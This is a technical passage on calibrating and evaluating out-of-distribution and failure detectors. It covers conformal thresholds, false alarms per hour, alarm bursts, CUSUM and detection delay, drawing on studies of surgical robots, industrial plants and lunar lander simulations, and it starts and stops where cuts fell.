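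Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, if the distributions don't change, the miss rate stays below the limit throughout with high probability. With a 5% limit, 95% confidence and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the formula behind the guarantee requires about 18,000 confirmed OOD inputs before the system may accept any input on its own. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, the person would have to check every input until the total reached about 18 million. The number is this large because the guarantee has to hold at every threshold and at every moment. For one threshold fixed in advance and checked once, 59 OOD inputs without a miss would be enough.

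The guarantee also assumes a fixed mix of OOD inputs, although the method exists because that mix can change. Vishwakarma and colleagues propose estimating the miss rate from only recent labels for when the mix changes. This shortens the period in which the miss rate exceeds the limit but doesn't eliminate it.

The method suits brain scans because a doctor can check a flagged scan before anyone acts on it. In a fast control loop, the fallback has to act before a person can label anything. An operator who reviews the recordings later finds a missed input only after the machine has acted on it, though the operator's labels could still improve the threshold for the next day or for the rest of a fleet.

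### Conformal calibration

The 95% method takes the validation scores at face value, which is risky when there are few of them. Conformal calibration corrects for the size of the sample. The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α and collects n clean scores that played no part in training or tuning. After sorting them from lowest to highest, the engineer sets the threshold at the score whose rank is

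⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Any later score above the threshold raises an alarm.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* uses this rule with n = 19 and α = 0.05. Each score is the detector's highest value during one successful run. The rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores.

If the 19 old runs and one new successful run are exchangeable, every order in which the 20 could have occurred is equally likely. The new run then has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of having the highest score and so exceeding the threshold. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as ties are negligible.

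A 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 clean runs. With only 18, the formula would set the threshold at the 19th score, which doesn't exist. A 0.1% rate requires at least 999 clean runs, and setting a separate 5% threshold for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would require at least 19 images per class.

The surgical detector uses two cameras and has a separate threshold for each camera and task. With the wrist camera, it raised false alarms on 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%) and caught 95.6% of failures. Across four random training seeds, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The guaranteed limit of 5% on false alarms applies to each camera separately. If the robot stopped when either camera raised an alarm, the guaranteed limit would rise to 10%, although the measured rate was still 2.5%.

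### When the average is not enough

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the team might have recorded. The team has only one of those sets, and its threshold may be too low. For independent runs, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 calibration scores happen to fall in the lower 90% of the distribution. The probability of that is

0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135

A team that follows the procedure correctly therefore has a 13.5% chance of a false-alarm rate above 10%, twice its target. With four tasks, each calibrated separately on 19 runs, the chance that at least one exceeds 10% is about 44%.

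Both of the wrist camera's false alarms came from the same task, in 2 of its 20 successful runs. That could be bad luck in calibration or in the test. Twenty runs are too few to tell, because a detector that raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs would still raise none in 20 such runs 12% of the time.

More clean runs make a bad threshold less likely, even though the average stays at 5%:

| Clean runs | Threshold | Chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% |
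|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest score | 13.5% |
| 59 | Third-largest score | 5.7% |
| 99 | Fifth-largest score | 2.5% |
| 199 | Tenth-largest score | 0.4% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the theory on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They calibrated a detector on 53 separate batches of 10,000, aiming for 10% false alarms, and measured the true rate on the remaining images. The rates varied as the theory predicts, which for batches of that size means a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

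Class-wise thresholds depend on much smaller samples. With 50 calibration images per class, the rule sets each threshold at the second-largest score, and each class has a 3.4% chance of a false-alarm rate above 10%. Across 1,000 classes, about 34 would exceed that rate.

A stronger guarantee covers the team's actual calibration set, in the form "with 95% confidence, this threshold gives at most 5% false alarms". If the threshold is the largest score, 0.95ⁿ must be below 0.05, which requires 59 runs instead of 19. With 93 runs, the team could use the second-largest score.

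*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee of this kind for systems that combine several scores. Eleven detectors, each with a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, could together produce false alarms on up to 55% of inputs. For each score, the method instead calculates the share of calibration inputs that scored at least as high as the new input. It raises an alarm if the smallest of these shares are small enough. With eleven scores and a total false alarm rate limited to 10%, one score can trigger the alarm by itself only if its share is below about 0.3%. The calibration set has to be large to measure shares that small reliably, and Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 images.

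### Correcting published AUROCs

The same uncertainty affects benchmark results, because every point on an ROC curve uses a false-alarm rate estimated from a limited number of ID images. Novello and colleagues replace each estimate with an upper limit. With 99% confidence, all the actual false-alarm rates on the curve are at or below their limits. The area under the corrected curve is the conformal AUROC.

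The correction lowered most AUROCs by 1 to 2 points when applied to 18 detectors from OpenOOD. On the CIFAR-10 near-OOD sets, k-nearest neighbours fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. On the far-OOD sets for a 200-class version of ImageNet, ASH fell from 94.2% to 93.1%. On the CIFAR-10 far-OOD sets, ViM led k-nearest neighbours by only 0.04 points, while the correction lowered each by about 0.9 points. The corrections were larger and varied more on a separate collection of anomaly-detection datasets, many of them much smaller.

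The limits hold for all thresholds at once, so an engineer can look at the whole corrected curve before picking an operating point. This makes the corrected curve more useful than its area. The correction applies only to the ID data, so the detection rates are still ordinary estimates that depend on which OOD images the benchmark contains.

### Why normal data can't limit misses

No method that uses only ID data can guarantee a miss rate. Magesh and colleagues state that any such guarantee needs prior information about the possible OOD distributions, which is rarely available. For example, a detector that gave every input a random score could be conformally calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate, but it would miss 95% of OOD inputs.

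Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) make the same distinction for their detector in *The Signal in the Noise*. The detector maps each image back to the random noise that a generative model would have started from and checks whether that noise looks ordinary. They say that ID data is enough to choose a false-alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against misses also requires OOD data. They expect a poorly trained generative model to cause more misses without changing the false-alarm rate the engineer set.

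In the surgical robot study, for example, the researchers calibrated several scores on the same successful runs with the same 5% target. With the wrist camera, their main score caught 95.6% of failures. Another score, based on how uncertain the same model was about its prediction, caught 4.1% and raised no false alarms in 80 successful runs. The team could not have seen the second score's weakness in the calibration data, and discovered it by recording or provoking 320 failures.

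Like an AUROC, a measured detection rate depends on the OOD data in the test. Magesh and colleagues tested an energy detector on CIFAR-10. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 97% of one set of scene photographs and 42% of house-number images. Their combination of nine scores narrowed the range to between 95% and 98% across four OOD datasets. This makes an unexpectedly low detection rate on new data less likely, but the rate on a fifth dataset could still fall outside that range.

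### What breaks the false-alarm guarantee

Even the guarantee on false alarms depends on later normal inputs being exchangeable with the calibration data. This assumption can fail without any single input looking strange.

One cause is a change in how often each class appears. With a single threshold, the overall false-alarm rate is the average of the class rates, weighted by how common each class is. For CIFAR-10, Guarrera and colleagues simulated 100,000 random changes in the mix, and the overall rate typically moved by about one percentage point. The effect is larger when the class rates differ more. The nearest-neighbour detector that raised false alarms on 67.5% of images of one traffic sign would have an overall rate of about 24% on a road where that sign made up 30% of all signs and the false-alarm rate on the others averaged 5%. Separate thresholds for each class protect against this,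 provided that the images within each class look the same as before.

Both kinds of threshold fail when the scores drift. Suppose that scores for normal inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. If a scratched lens or a worn joint raises all the scores by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 13%. If they rise by a full standard deviation, it reaches 26%. Downward drift is harder to notice because it causes fewer alarms and more misses.

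A mismatch of this second kind can exist as soon as a detector is deployed. The surgical detector was trained on a human expert's demonstrations, but it monitors a robot trained to imitate them. The robot's successful runs had median scores 2% to 8% lower than the expert's. A threshold calibrated on the demonstrations would probably have been too high, so the researchers calibrated it on the robot's own runs.

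Correlated data makes a calibration set look larger than it is. Suppose a car records 19,000 frames on 19 drives. If weather and lighting determine most of a frame's score, the scores from one drive tend to be high or low together, and the set holds little more information than 19 independent observations. Using one score per run, as the surgical robot's designers did, deals with correlation within a run. It doesn't deal with correlation between runs, which remains a problem if the team recorded all 19 on one afternoon, under the same lamp and with the same instrument.

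An engineer can catch some of these problems by regularly counting false alarms on recent runs that went well, then recalibrating on those runs. But recalibration treats whatever has changed as normal. If a gripper wears out slowly and its scores rise, each new threshold will be a little higher than the last, and the detector may not raise an alarm until the gripper drops something.

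## From error rates to alarms per hour

The fifth premise is that a detector's error rates result in a tolerable number of alarms. A false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that a detector flags, but an operator has to deal with alarms per hour or per day. Multiplying the rate by the number of clean inputs per hour gives the number of false alarms per hour. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so if all of them are clean, the customary 5% false-alarm rate means 5,400 false alarms an hour.

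| False-alarm rate | 30 decisions a second | 10 decisions a second | One decision every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 an hour | 1,800 an hour | 6 an hour |
| 1% | 1,080 an hour | 360 an hour | 29 a day |
| 0.1% | 108 an hour | 36 an hour | 3 a day |
| One in a million | 1 every 9 hours | 1 every 28 hours | 1 a year |

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, did this conversion for surveillance cameras. The detectors scored each frame by its distance from the most similar frames of normal footage. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unusual frames, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour when the normal footage came from the same dataset as the test footage, and 32,456 when it came from another. At 10 frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so these medians amount to 73% and 90% of clean frames. On unfamiliar scenes, the detectors flagged clean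 frames about as often as unusual ones, so they performed about as well as random guessing.

These detectors were weak, with an average AUROC of 0.70 on familiar scenes and 0.50 on unfamiliar ones, so we can infer little from the result about a detector that scores 0.99. Rashidi also counts every flagged frame as an alarm, which gives about nine alarms a second. A guard watching the screen would probably experience them as one nearly continuous alarm.

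### Aiming for one false alarm in 1,000 hours

Suppose a machine makes 10 decisions a second and its designers will accept one false alarm per 1,000 hours. It makes 36 million decisions in that time, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 2.8 in 100 million. Detector A, from the discussion of AUROC, has bell-curve scores that give an AUROC of 0.99. At that false-alarm rate, it would catch less than 2% of OOD inputs.

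Testing such a low rate takes a long time. If false alarms occur independently, at an average of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

exp(−T/1000)

If the false-alarm rate were exactly at the acceptable limit, the chance of seeing no false alarms would fall to 5% at about 3,000 hours. The designers therefore need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm, or 125 days of continuous running, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 4,700 hours in total. A hundred machines could complete the 3,000 hours in little more than a day, but one day's weather and lighting wouldn't represent a year's.

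An easier way to reduce false alarms is to make fewer decisions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. The pedestrian-recognition component processes 10 images a second, and one requirement allows false positives on at most 0.1% of them. If the component ran continuously, that would allow 36 false positives an hour. But it checks camera images only when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. If the radar predicted one for a total of ten seconds an hour, the requirement would allow one false positive every ten hours.

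Another option is to test batches of inputs for a change of distribution instead of scoring each input. False alarms still accumulate over repeated tests. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day, has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days if the days are independent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several batch detectors over 30 days. With batches of fewer than 200 samples, the population stability index, which compares how often values fall into each of several ranges, raised false alarms on nearly all 30 days. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, reduced false alarms in the three detectors based on statistical tests but made them less sensitive to real changes.

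### How many alarms are genuine

If OOD inputs are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is OOD and the detector catches 95% of those frames. A million frames then contain 100 OOD frames, of which the detector flags 95. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean frames. Only 95 of its 50,090 flags, about 0.2%, are correct.

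If the detection rate stays at 95%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% reduces the number of false flags to about 1,000 and raises the share of correct flags to about 9%. But a stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate too. Detector A catches 95% at the first setting but only 58% at the second, so about 5% of its flags would be correct at the second. For half of the flags to be correct at a detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500.

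A detector can be useful even when only a small share of its alarms are correct. If each alarm triggers a fallback that slows a machine slightly for a tenth of a second, 10 false alarms for every correct one might be acceptable. But an operator who has to check 500 alarms to find one real problem is likely to stop checking them.

### Why alarms come in bursts

All of these figures are based on counts of inputs, and consecutive inputs are rarely independent. At 30 frames a second, a car that spends two seconds under a dark bridge records 60 nearly identical frames. If the darkness pushes one frame over the threshold, it will probably do the same to most of the others.

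The 5,400 flagged frames in an hour could therefore amount to very different numbers of alarms. If frames were independent, they would form about 5,130 separate alarms, nearly all of them a single frame long. If they came in bursts of five seconds, they would form 36 alarms. They could also form one three-minute alarm.

Bursts also change the share of alarms that are genuine. One OOD frame in 10,000 is about 11 frames an hour, which could all come from one object in view for a third of a second. If the detector catches that object and the false flags form 36 bursts, one alarm in 37 is genuine, or nearly 3% instead of 0.2%.

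*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence that false alarms come in bursts. Ten volunteers carried a phone that monitored audio for sounds of distress, and it produced 2,180 false alarms over 182 hours. Merging contiguous alarms with a 30-minute timeout reduced the total to 64. For one volunteer, merging reduced the count over 13.5 hours from 1,197 to 14. But the timeout could hide a real emergency that began soon after a false alarm.

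Physicists searching for gravitational waves have the same counting problem, because random noise can keep a detector's output above the threshold for many consecutive samples. *The False Alarms induced by Gaussian Noise in Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2022) counts each such peak as one false alarm, since only the peaks are independent enough to follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random events over time. The 3,000-hour calculation above also uses this model, so it applies to separate alarms, not to flagged frames.

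Correlation also makes a common shortcut for setting thresholds inaccurate. If a detector has a false-alarm probability of α at each independent step, its first false alarm comes after 1/α steps on average. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) tested this with detectors that compare a moving window of recent data with older data. Consecutive windows overlap, so their results are correlated, and the first false alarm came later than the formula predicts. A threshold set with the formula is therefore stricter than the engineer intended, and the detector misses more real changes.

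A safer method is to measure the alarm rate on a long, continuous recording or simulation. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) does this for detectors in control loops, where the differences between predicted and measured values are correlated from one step to the next. The procedure is to run a simulation at each of many thresholds, record the false-alarm rates in a table, and interpolate to find the threshold for the desired rate. The accuracy of that threshold depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

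### Requiring several flagged frames in a row

A persistence rule raises the alarm only after several consecutive flagged frames. The table gives false alarms per hour at 30 frames per second when the detector flags 5% of clean frames. In the right-hand column, each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another flagged frame, so the average run is 10 frames long.

| Flagged frames required | Independent frames | Correlated frames |
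|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,130 | 540 |
| 3 | 13 | 437 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 354 |
| 30 | practically none | 25 |

Requiring five flagged frames in a row cuts thousands of alarms an hour to one every 31 hours if the frames are independent, but removes only about a third of the alarms if they are correlated. Raising 5% to the fifth power assumes independence, so for correlated frames it underestimates the alarm rate by a factor of about 11,000.

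The rule also makes the detector miss some objects. Suppose an object is in view for three frames and the detector flags each frame independently with a probability of 95%. A rule that requires one flagged frame almost always catches the object, a rule that requires three catches it 86% of the time, and a rule that requires five never does. Every persistence rule also delays the alarms it keeps.

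Such rules remove false alarms caused by brief flickers, but not those caused by a scene that looks unusual for several seconds. Hospital monitors seem to produce many brief false alarms. According to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), waiting 15 seconds before sounding a blood-oxygen alarm reduced false alarms by 60%. In a trauma unit that recorded 316,688 alarms in a year, a five-second delay would have removed 49% of them.

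A related rule, hysteresis, uses two thresholds. The alarm starts when the score rises above the upper one and ends only when the score falls below the lower one, so small fluctuations around a single value can't switch it on and off. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses hysteresis in a monitor for driving situations that call for special behaviour, such as an approaching emergency vehicle. But a false alarm can last longer than it would with the upper threshold alone, because the score has to fall further to end it.

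A detector can also use time by taking several frames as input. *CODiT* (2022) scores windows of consecutive frames and sets a conformal limit on false alarms. But more frames don't always help much. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for a system that locates objects in 3D. At a detection rate of 95%, increasing the monitor's input from one frame to eight lowered the false-alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%, probably because the extra frames contained much the same information as the first.

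### Alarm episodes and alarm burden

An alarm episode is an unbroken run of flagged inputs. Alarm burden is the load alarms place on the people or machine that must respond to them. Measuring it takes at least two numbers, the false alarm episodes per hour and the share of normal time spent in alarm. A detector that alarms continuously all day has only one episode, so it would look excellent on the hourly rate alone. The share of time is also insufficient by itself, because it is the same for one three-minute alarm as for thousands of brief ones that add up to three minutes.

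Common metrics also don't account for the number of separate false alarms. *DQE* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of false alarms with the same total duration, one of them split into more, scattered pieces. Both sets had an AUROC of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.13. The paper's own metric gave the scattered set a lower score, 0.54 against 0.68. However, it averages over all thresholds, as AUROC does, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

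Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, measured alarm burden on a small industrial testbed. They set the threshold so that 1.4% of one-minute windows in a normal recording exceeded it, then tested on a different recording that contained attacks. A detector that combined all the data sources was in alarm during 93% to 95% of the windows outside the labelled attacks. Some of those alarms may have been responses to lasting effects of the attacks, but the detector could distinguish the two recordings even before the first attack, so much of the increase probably came from other differences between them.

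The same detector appeared to catch 96% of attacks when any attack that overlapped an alarm counted as detected. It raised an average of only 1.3 alarm episodes per test, the longest lasting 3.8 hours, and a single episode could overlap many attacks. When Ozbek and colleagues let each episode count for at most one attack, the detection rate fell to 12%. They made this rule deliberately strict and don't recommend it for every purpose. If the right response to an attack is to shut the plant down, for instance, one alarm may be enough for a series of attacks.

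Studies of industrial monitoring often omit such measures. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) examined 18 reviews and comparisons of the datasets used to test attack detectors for industrial control systems. None reported tests on a continuous stream of data, and only two covered threshold-setting well. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend adding false alarms per unit of time, detection delay and alarms per attack to the usual measures. Their evidence comes from reviews, so individual experiments may have done better.

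Some studies count false alarms in units closer to operations, but these also need converting. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) compares monitors for a sensor network at a fixed missed-alarm rate, and counts a sensor as a false alarm if its alarm comes before any fault. The longer the network runs, the more of its healthy sensors will have had at least one false alarm, so the false-alarm rate means little without the length of the test.

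In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) count false alarms per successful robot run. Their monitors raise an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold. In one set of simulated tasks, two monitors had nearly the same AUROC, 0.988 and 0.991, but the first interrupted 6% of successful runs with false alarms and the second interrupted 3%. A robot that completes 60 runs an hour would be interrupted about four times an hour with the first monitor and about twice with the second.

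### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a study from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the number of alarms a control room could handle. It compares 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 53 data channels, and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels.

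The detectors belong to four families: classical, neural, dependency and causal. The classical detectors use established statistics, such as how well a few underlying patterns reproduce the current readings. The neural detectors are an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings. The dependency and causal detectors learn how channels normally influence one another and look for departures.

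Each detector was trained on normal data from the process it would monitor. Blakely then imitated tampering by altering copies of the recorded data with artificial disturbances, scaled to each channel's normal range. Seven kinds of disturbance could be applied to both processes, and two more only to the real plant. The main results use the second of four severity levels, where the altered values are often well outside normal operation but within the permitted range.

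Both processes supplied one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. Before seeing any results, Blakely chose a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. A rate of 1% would have meant about 29 a day. The table gives the share of disturbed samples flagged at the 0.1% setting by the best detector in each family for each disturbance. The medians cover the seven shared disturbances and were calculated for this report from the published results.

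| Family | Sensor drift, simulator | Sensor drift, real plant | Median, simulator | Median, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Dependency | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Causal | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

All four families of detectors caught simulated sensor drift perfectly, but only the classical family did so on the real plant. The simulator's drift results alone would therefore have given an engineer no reason to prefer one family to another. But for one disturbance, the classical detectors' best detection rate fell from 1.00 on the simulator to 0.06 on the plant. None of the four families detected another disturbance on either process.

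These rates count samples, so 0.10 means that the neural detectors flagged a tenth of the drifted samples, not that they detected a tenth of the drifts. An hour-long drift affects 120 samples, and 12 flagged samples might be plenty to alert an operator. False alarms are also counted in samples, so three flagged samples a day could be three separate alarms or one alarm lasting 90 seconds. The forecasting network gives only about one score for every 20 samples, so at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate it would raise a false alarm about once a week. Blakely points out that the budget therefore sets an upper limit on alarms, not the exact number of interruptions.

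The order of the detectors carried over better than their detection rates. Blakely compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. At the 0.1% setting it was 0.54, with about 22% of pairs in opposite orders. Ranking by AUROC gave 0.56. The evidence is weak because there were few detectors and disturbances, and the agreement was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used only the second severity level. Blakely claims only a positive association. That might justify using a simulator to shortlist detectors, but their detection rates at a given alarm budget would still have to be measured at the plant.

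The real plant may be harder for reasons other than being real, since the two processes differ in many other ways. Blakely says that the design can't separate the effect of simulation from the effect of changing plants. The disturbances were artificial and didn't adapt to the detectors, as a skilled attacker's might. Changes to the controls were written into old recordings, so the rest of the plant couldn't respond to them. Every detector ran with one fixed configuration, and four of them saw only some of the channels.

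The alarm budget is also uncertain. Blakely set the thresholds on data the detectors had seen in training, and the test period fell within the training period. False alarms on new data could well exceed three a day. The difference can be large, as on the testbed where a nominal 1.4% became more than 90%. Both processes also ran almost entirely at steady state. Blakely expects neural detectors to overtake the classical ones in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes what it makes, but the sodium facility's record contained no startups or shutdowns to test this on.

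## Whether the alarm comes in time

The sixth premise is that alarms come early enough for the fallback to work. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault, or any other lasting change, to the first alarm. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't measure this delay.

When a detector never fires, testers usually count the delay as the time to the end of the recording, which mixes slow alarms with missing ones. If 300 steps remain when a fault starts, a detector that fires at once in half the runs and never in the other half has the same average delay as one that always fires after 150 steps.

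### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of a real change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of random readings whose average rises at reading 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. A detector that adds up evidence over time, with its threshold at 2, raises the alarm 60 readings after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would react much sooner but would also raise a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay lasts one second if there are 60 readings a second, and two months if there is one a day.

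An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots the average delay before an alarm against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* uses AMOC curves to evaluate the detection of rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge records no rain, which is also the most common correct reading. The dissertation rejects AUROC here because that metric would score every day separately, while the network's managers need only the first alarm to send a technician.

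The table shows the trade-off for one method, which predicts each gauge's rainfall from its neighbours. In these simulations, 5% of the gauges were blocked, and the method missed 5% of the blocked gauges. The percentages in the table are the share of alarms that were false, not the share of healthy gauges that raised an alarm.

| Average delay | False alarms, Oklahoma | False alarms, Kenya |
|---|---|---|
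| 15 days | 50% | 78% |
| 30 days | 3% | 45% |
| 60 days | 0% | 15% |
| 90 days | 0% | 15% |

In Oklahoma, waiting two more weeks removes nearly all the false alarms. Kenya has fewer stations, and its rain is rarer and more local. No threshold can remove all of the delay, because a blocked gauge gives the right reading on a dry day, so the fault can't show until it rains nearby.

### CUSUM and slow drift

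A threshold on single readings forgets each reading as soon as the next one arrives, so it does badly on small, lasting shifts. The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the current reading, μ is the normal average and k is a small allowance called the slack. The alarm sounds when the total, g, reaches a threshold h. In normal operation the total loses k per reading on average, and the formula stops it from going below zero. If the average reading rises by more than k, the total starts to climb. If the average rises by one standard deviation and the slack is half a standard deviation, the total gains half a standard deviation per reading and reaches a threshold of five standard deviations after about ten readings.

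JMP, a maker of statistics software, compares this setting with a threshold on single readings. The first row gives the average number of readings between false alarms, and the other rows give the average number from the shift to the alarm.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single readings | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
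| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM has fewer false alarms and still catches a shift of one standard deviation four times sooner. It is slower only on large shifts, which show up in a single reading. The slack determines which shifts it catches fastest, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the size of the shift the engineer most wants to catch.

No other method can do much better under ideal conditions. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. Xie and colleagues give the size of that delay as approximately

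delay ≈ |log α| / D

where α is the false-alarm rate per reading and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the readings are before and after the change. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages lie δ standard deviations apart, D is δ²/2. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer, from one in 1,000 readings to one in a million, only doubles it.

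In theory, CUSUM makes a strict alarm budget more practical when an unusual condition lasts. Detector A, the bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.99, caught less than 2% of OOD inputs at one false alarm per 1,000 hours and 10 decisions a second. At that rate, a threshold on single frames would take about 60 frames, or six seconds, to catch a lasting condition, while CUSUM would take about four frames. Both figures assume independent frames. If the frames are correlated, the engineer has to raise CUSUM's threshold, h, and accept a longer delay.

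### The best ranking and the slowest alarm

Mittag and colleagues measured delay as well as AUROC in their lunar lander tests. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and the fault started at step 166, leaving up to 334 steps to detect it. They counted a run without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps. The figures are averages over nine faults, with 20 runs for each.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
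| Dynamics model | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The dynamics model had the best AUROC of the eight detectors but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on clean validation data, whereas most of the others used a high percentile of clean scores. Faulty steps usually scored above clean ones, which gave the model a high AUROC, but they stayed below the threshold until late in the run. When the fault multiplied all of the lander's movements by a constant, the dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The time-series detector, which summarises recent readings with statistics such as averages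 and slopes, had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. When the fault affected movements only while the main engine fired, the dynamics model raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

The detectors ran at different false-alarm rates, so the table doesn't show that dynamics models are slow. A lower threshold would have made the dynamics model faster, but it would also have caused many false alarms. Its average FPR95 (here the false-alarm rate at 95% detection) was the lowest of the eight, but still 38%.

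Short delays need the same caution, because a detector that fires at random will eventually fire after a fault has started, and one that is always in alarm has no delay. CUSUM had the shortest delay on the main-engine fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms probably had little to do with the fault. CUSUM also did not lead on gradual drift, the fault that seemed to suit it best. The method adds up whatever quantity the engineer gives it, and if that quantity also drifts during a normal landing, the total does too.

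### When the score tracks the time

Normal changes during a landing can also distort the AUROC if it is computed in the obvious way, by comparing scores after the fault with scores before it. The later part of a landing differs from the earlier part even when nothing is wrong, so a detector whose scores tend to rise during every run will get a high AUROC.

Mittag and colleagues checked whether detector scores depended on the time of the reading by labelling clean runs as if a fault had started at step 166. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.812 on this imaginary fault. They then compared each score after a real fault with the score at the same step of a clean run that began identically. With this matched-time control, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the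 time of the reading. The dynamics model's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

Robot tests have a similar problem when a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds. A failing robot keeps trying until the time limit, so the length of a run reveals its outcome. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a monitor could gain from this by comparing it with a clock. The clock has no sensors and uses the number of steps so far as its score. Its threshold comes from successful runs, in the same way as the monitor's.

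Its main competitor was FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built for robots that learn by imitating people. FIPER uses two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the camera images are. To measure this, FIPER trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and the network copies badly on images unlike those. The second is how much the robot's possible action sequences vary, which FIPER measures by sampling many of them at each step. The alarm sounds only if both signals, each summed over a short recent window, exceed their thresholds.

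Requiring both signals delays the alarm. In one comparison averaged over five tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures, raising the alarm on average 30% of the way to the time limit, and flagged 35% of successful runs. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, it caught every failure after 2% of the time limit but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing scores 0.5. On PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. Both caught nearly all the failures, but the clock raised no alarm on 94% of successful runs, compared with only 44% for FIPER. Only about a fifth of FIPER's correct alarms came after the time by which 95% of the successful calibration runs had ended, so it wasn't simply flagging runs that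 had gone on too long.

### How much the length of a run gives away

Li and colleagues derive the highest balanced accuracy that any clock can reach. An alarm at a fixed step τ flags every run that is still going then and no others. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the share of failed runs that have. The alarm catches 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and leaves F_S(τ) of the successes alone, so

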